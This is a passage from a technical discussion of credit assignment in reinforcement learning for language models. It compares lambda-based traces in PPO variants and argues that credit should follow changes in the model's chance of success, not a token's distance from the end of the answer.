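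The training loss matters too. An ordinary critic improved with the new loss, though not as much as TPPO, and the new design deteriorated early with the old loss. TPPO outperformed PPO when the policy's λ was 1, 0.95 or 0, with λ = 0 applied to segments of text instead of single tokens.

### Whether recent tokens matter more

At a synapse, favouring recent activity makes sense because many actions are rewarded within a second or two. Text has no typical delay. The decisive step may come 50 tokens before the end or 9,000, depending on how much checking and explaining the model does afterwards. The earlier rule that a trace should last about as long as the delay gives λ = 0.9998 for a step 5,000 tokens before the end. Even then, the last token of the answer would get 2.7 times as much credit as that step.

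Parthasarathi and colleagues give a reason to trust late tokens more: their outcomes vary less. They do vary less, but largely because the result is nearly settled by then. If a model has a 98% chance of being right, even a perfect next step can add only two percentage points. An early choice of method can add far more, although measuring its effect takes more answers.

None of the experiments with GRPO-λ or S-trace shows that tokens near the end of an answer deserve extra credit. GRPO-λ did about equally well with weights that favoured either end, and S-trace gained mostly from choosing uncertain tokens, so a token's distance from the end is a poor guide to its importance.

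A token's distance from a change in the model's chance of success is a better basis for assigning credit. A false claim lowers that chance as soon as the model writes it, however much text follows. If the critic detects the drop, a trace of 20 tokens is long enough to penalise the right sentence. That would explain why a λ of 0.95 worked for the policy in VC-PPO once the critic had learned from undecayed outcomes. If the critic misses the drop, as it did in the answer about x = 0, the same trace leaves the false claim with almost no penalty.
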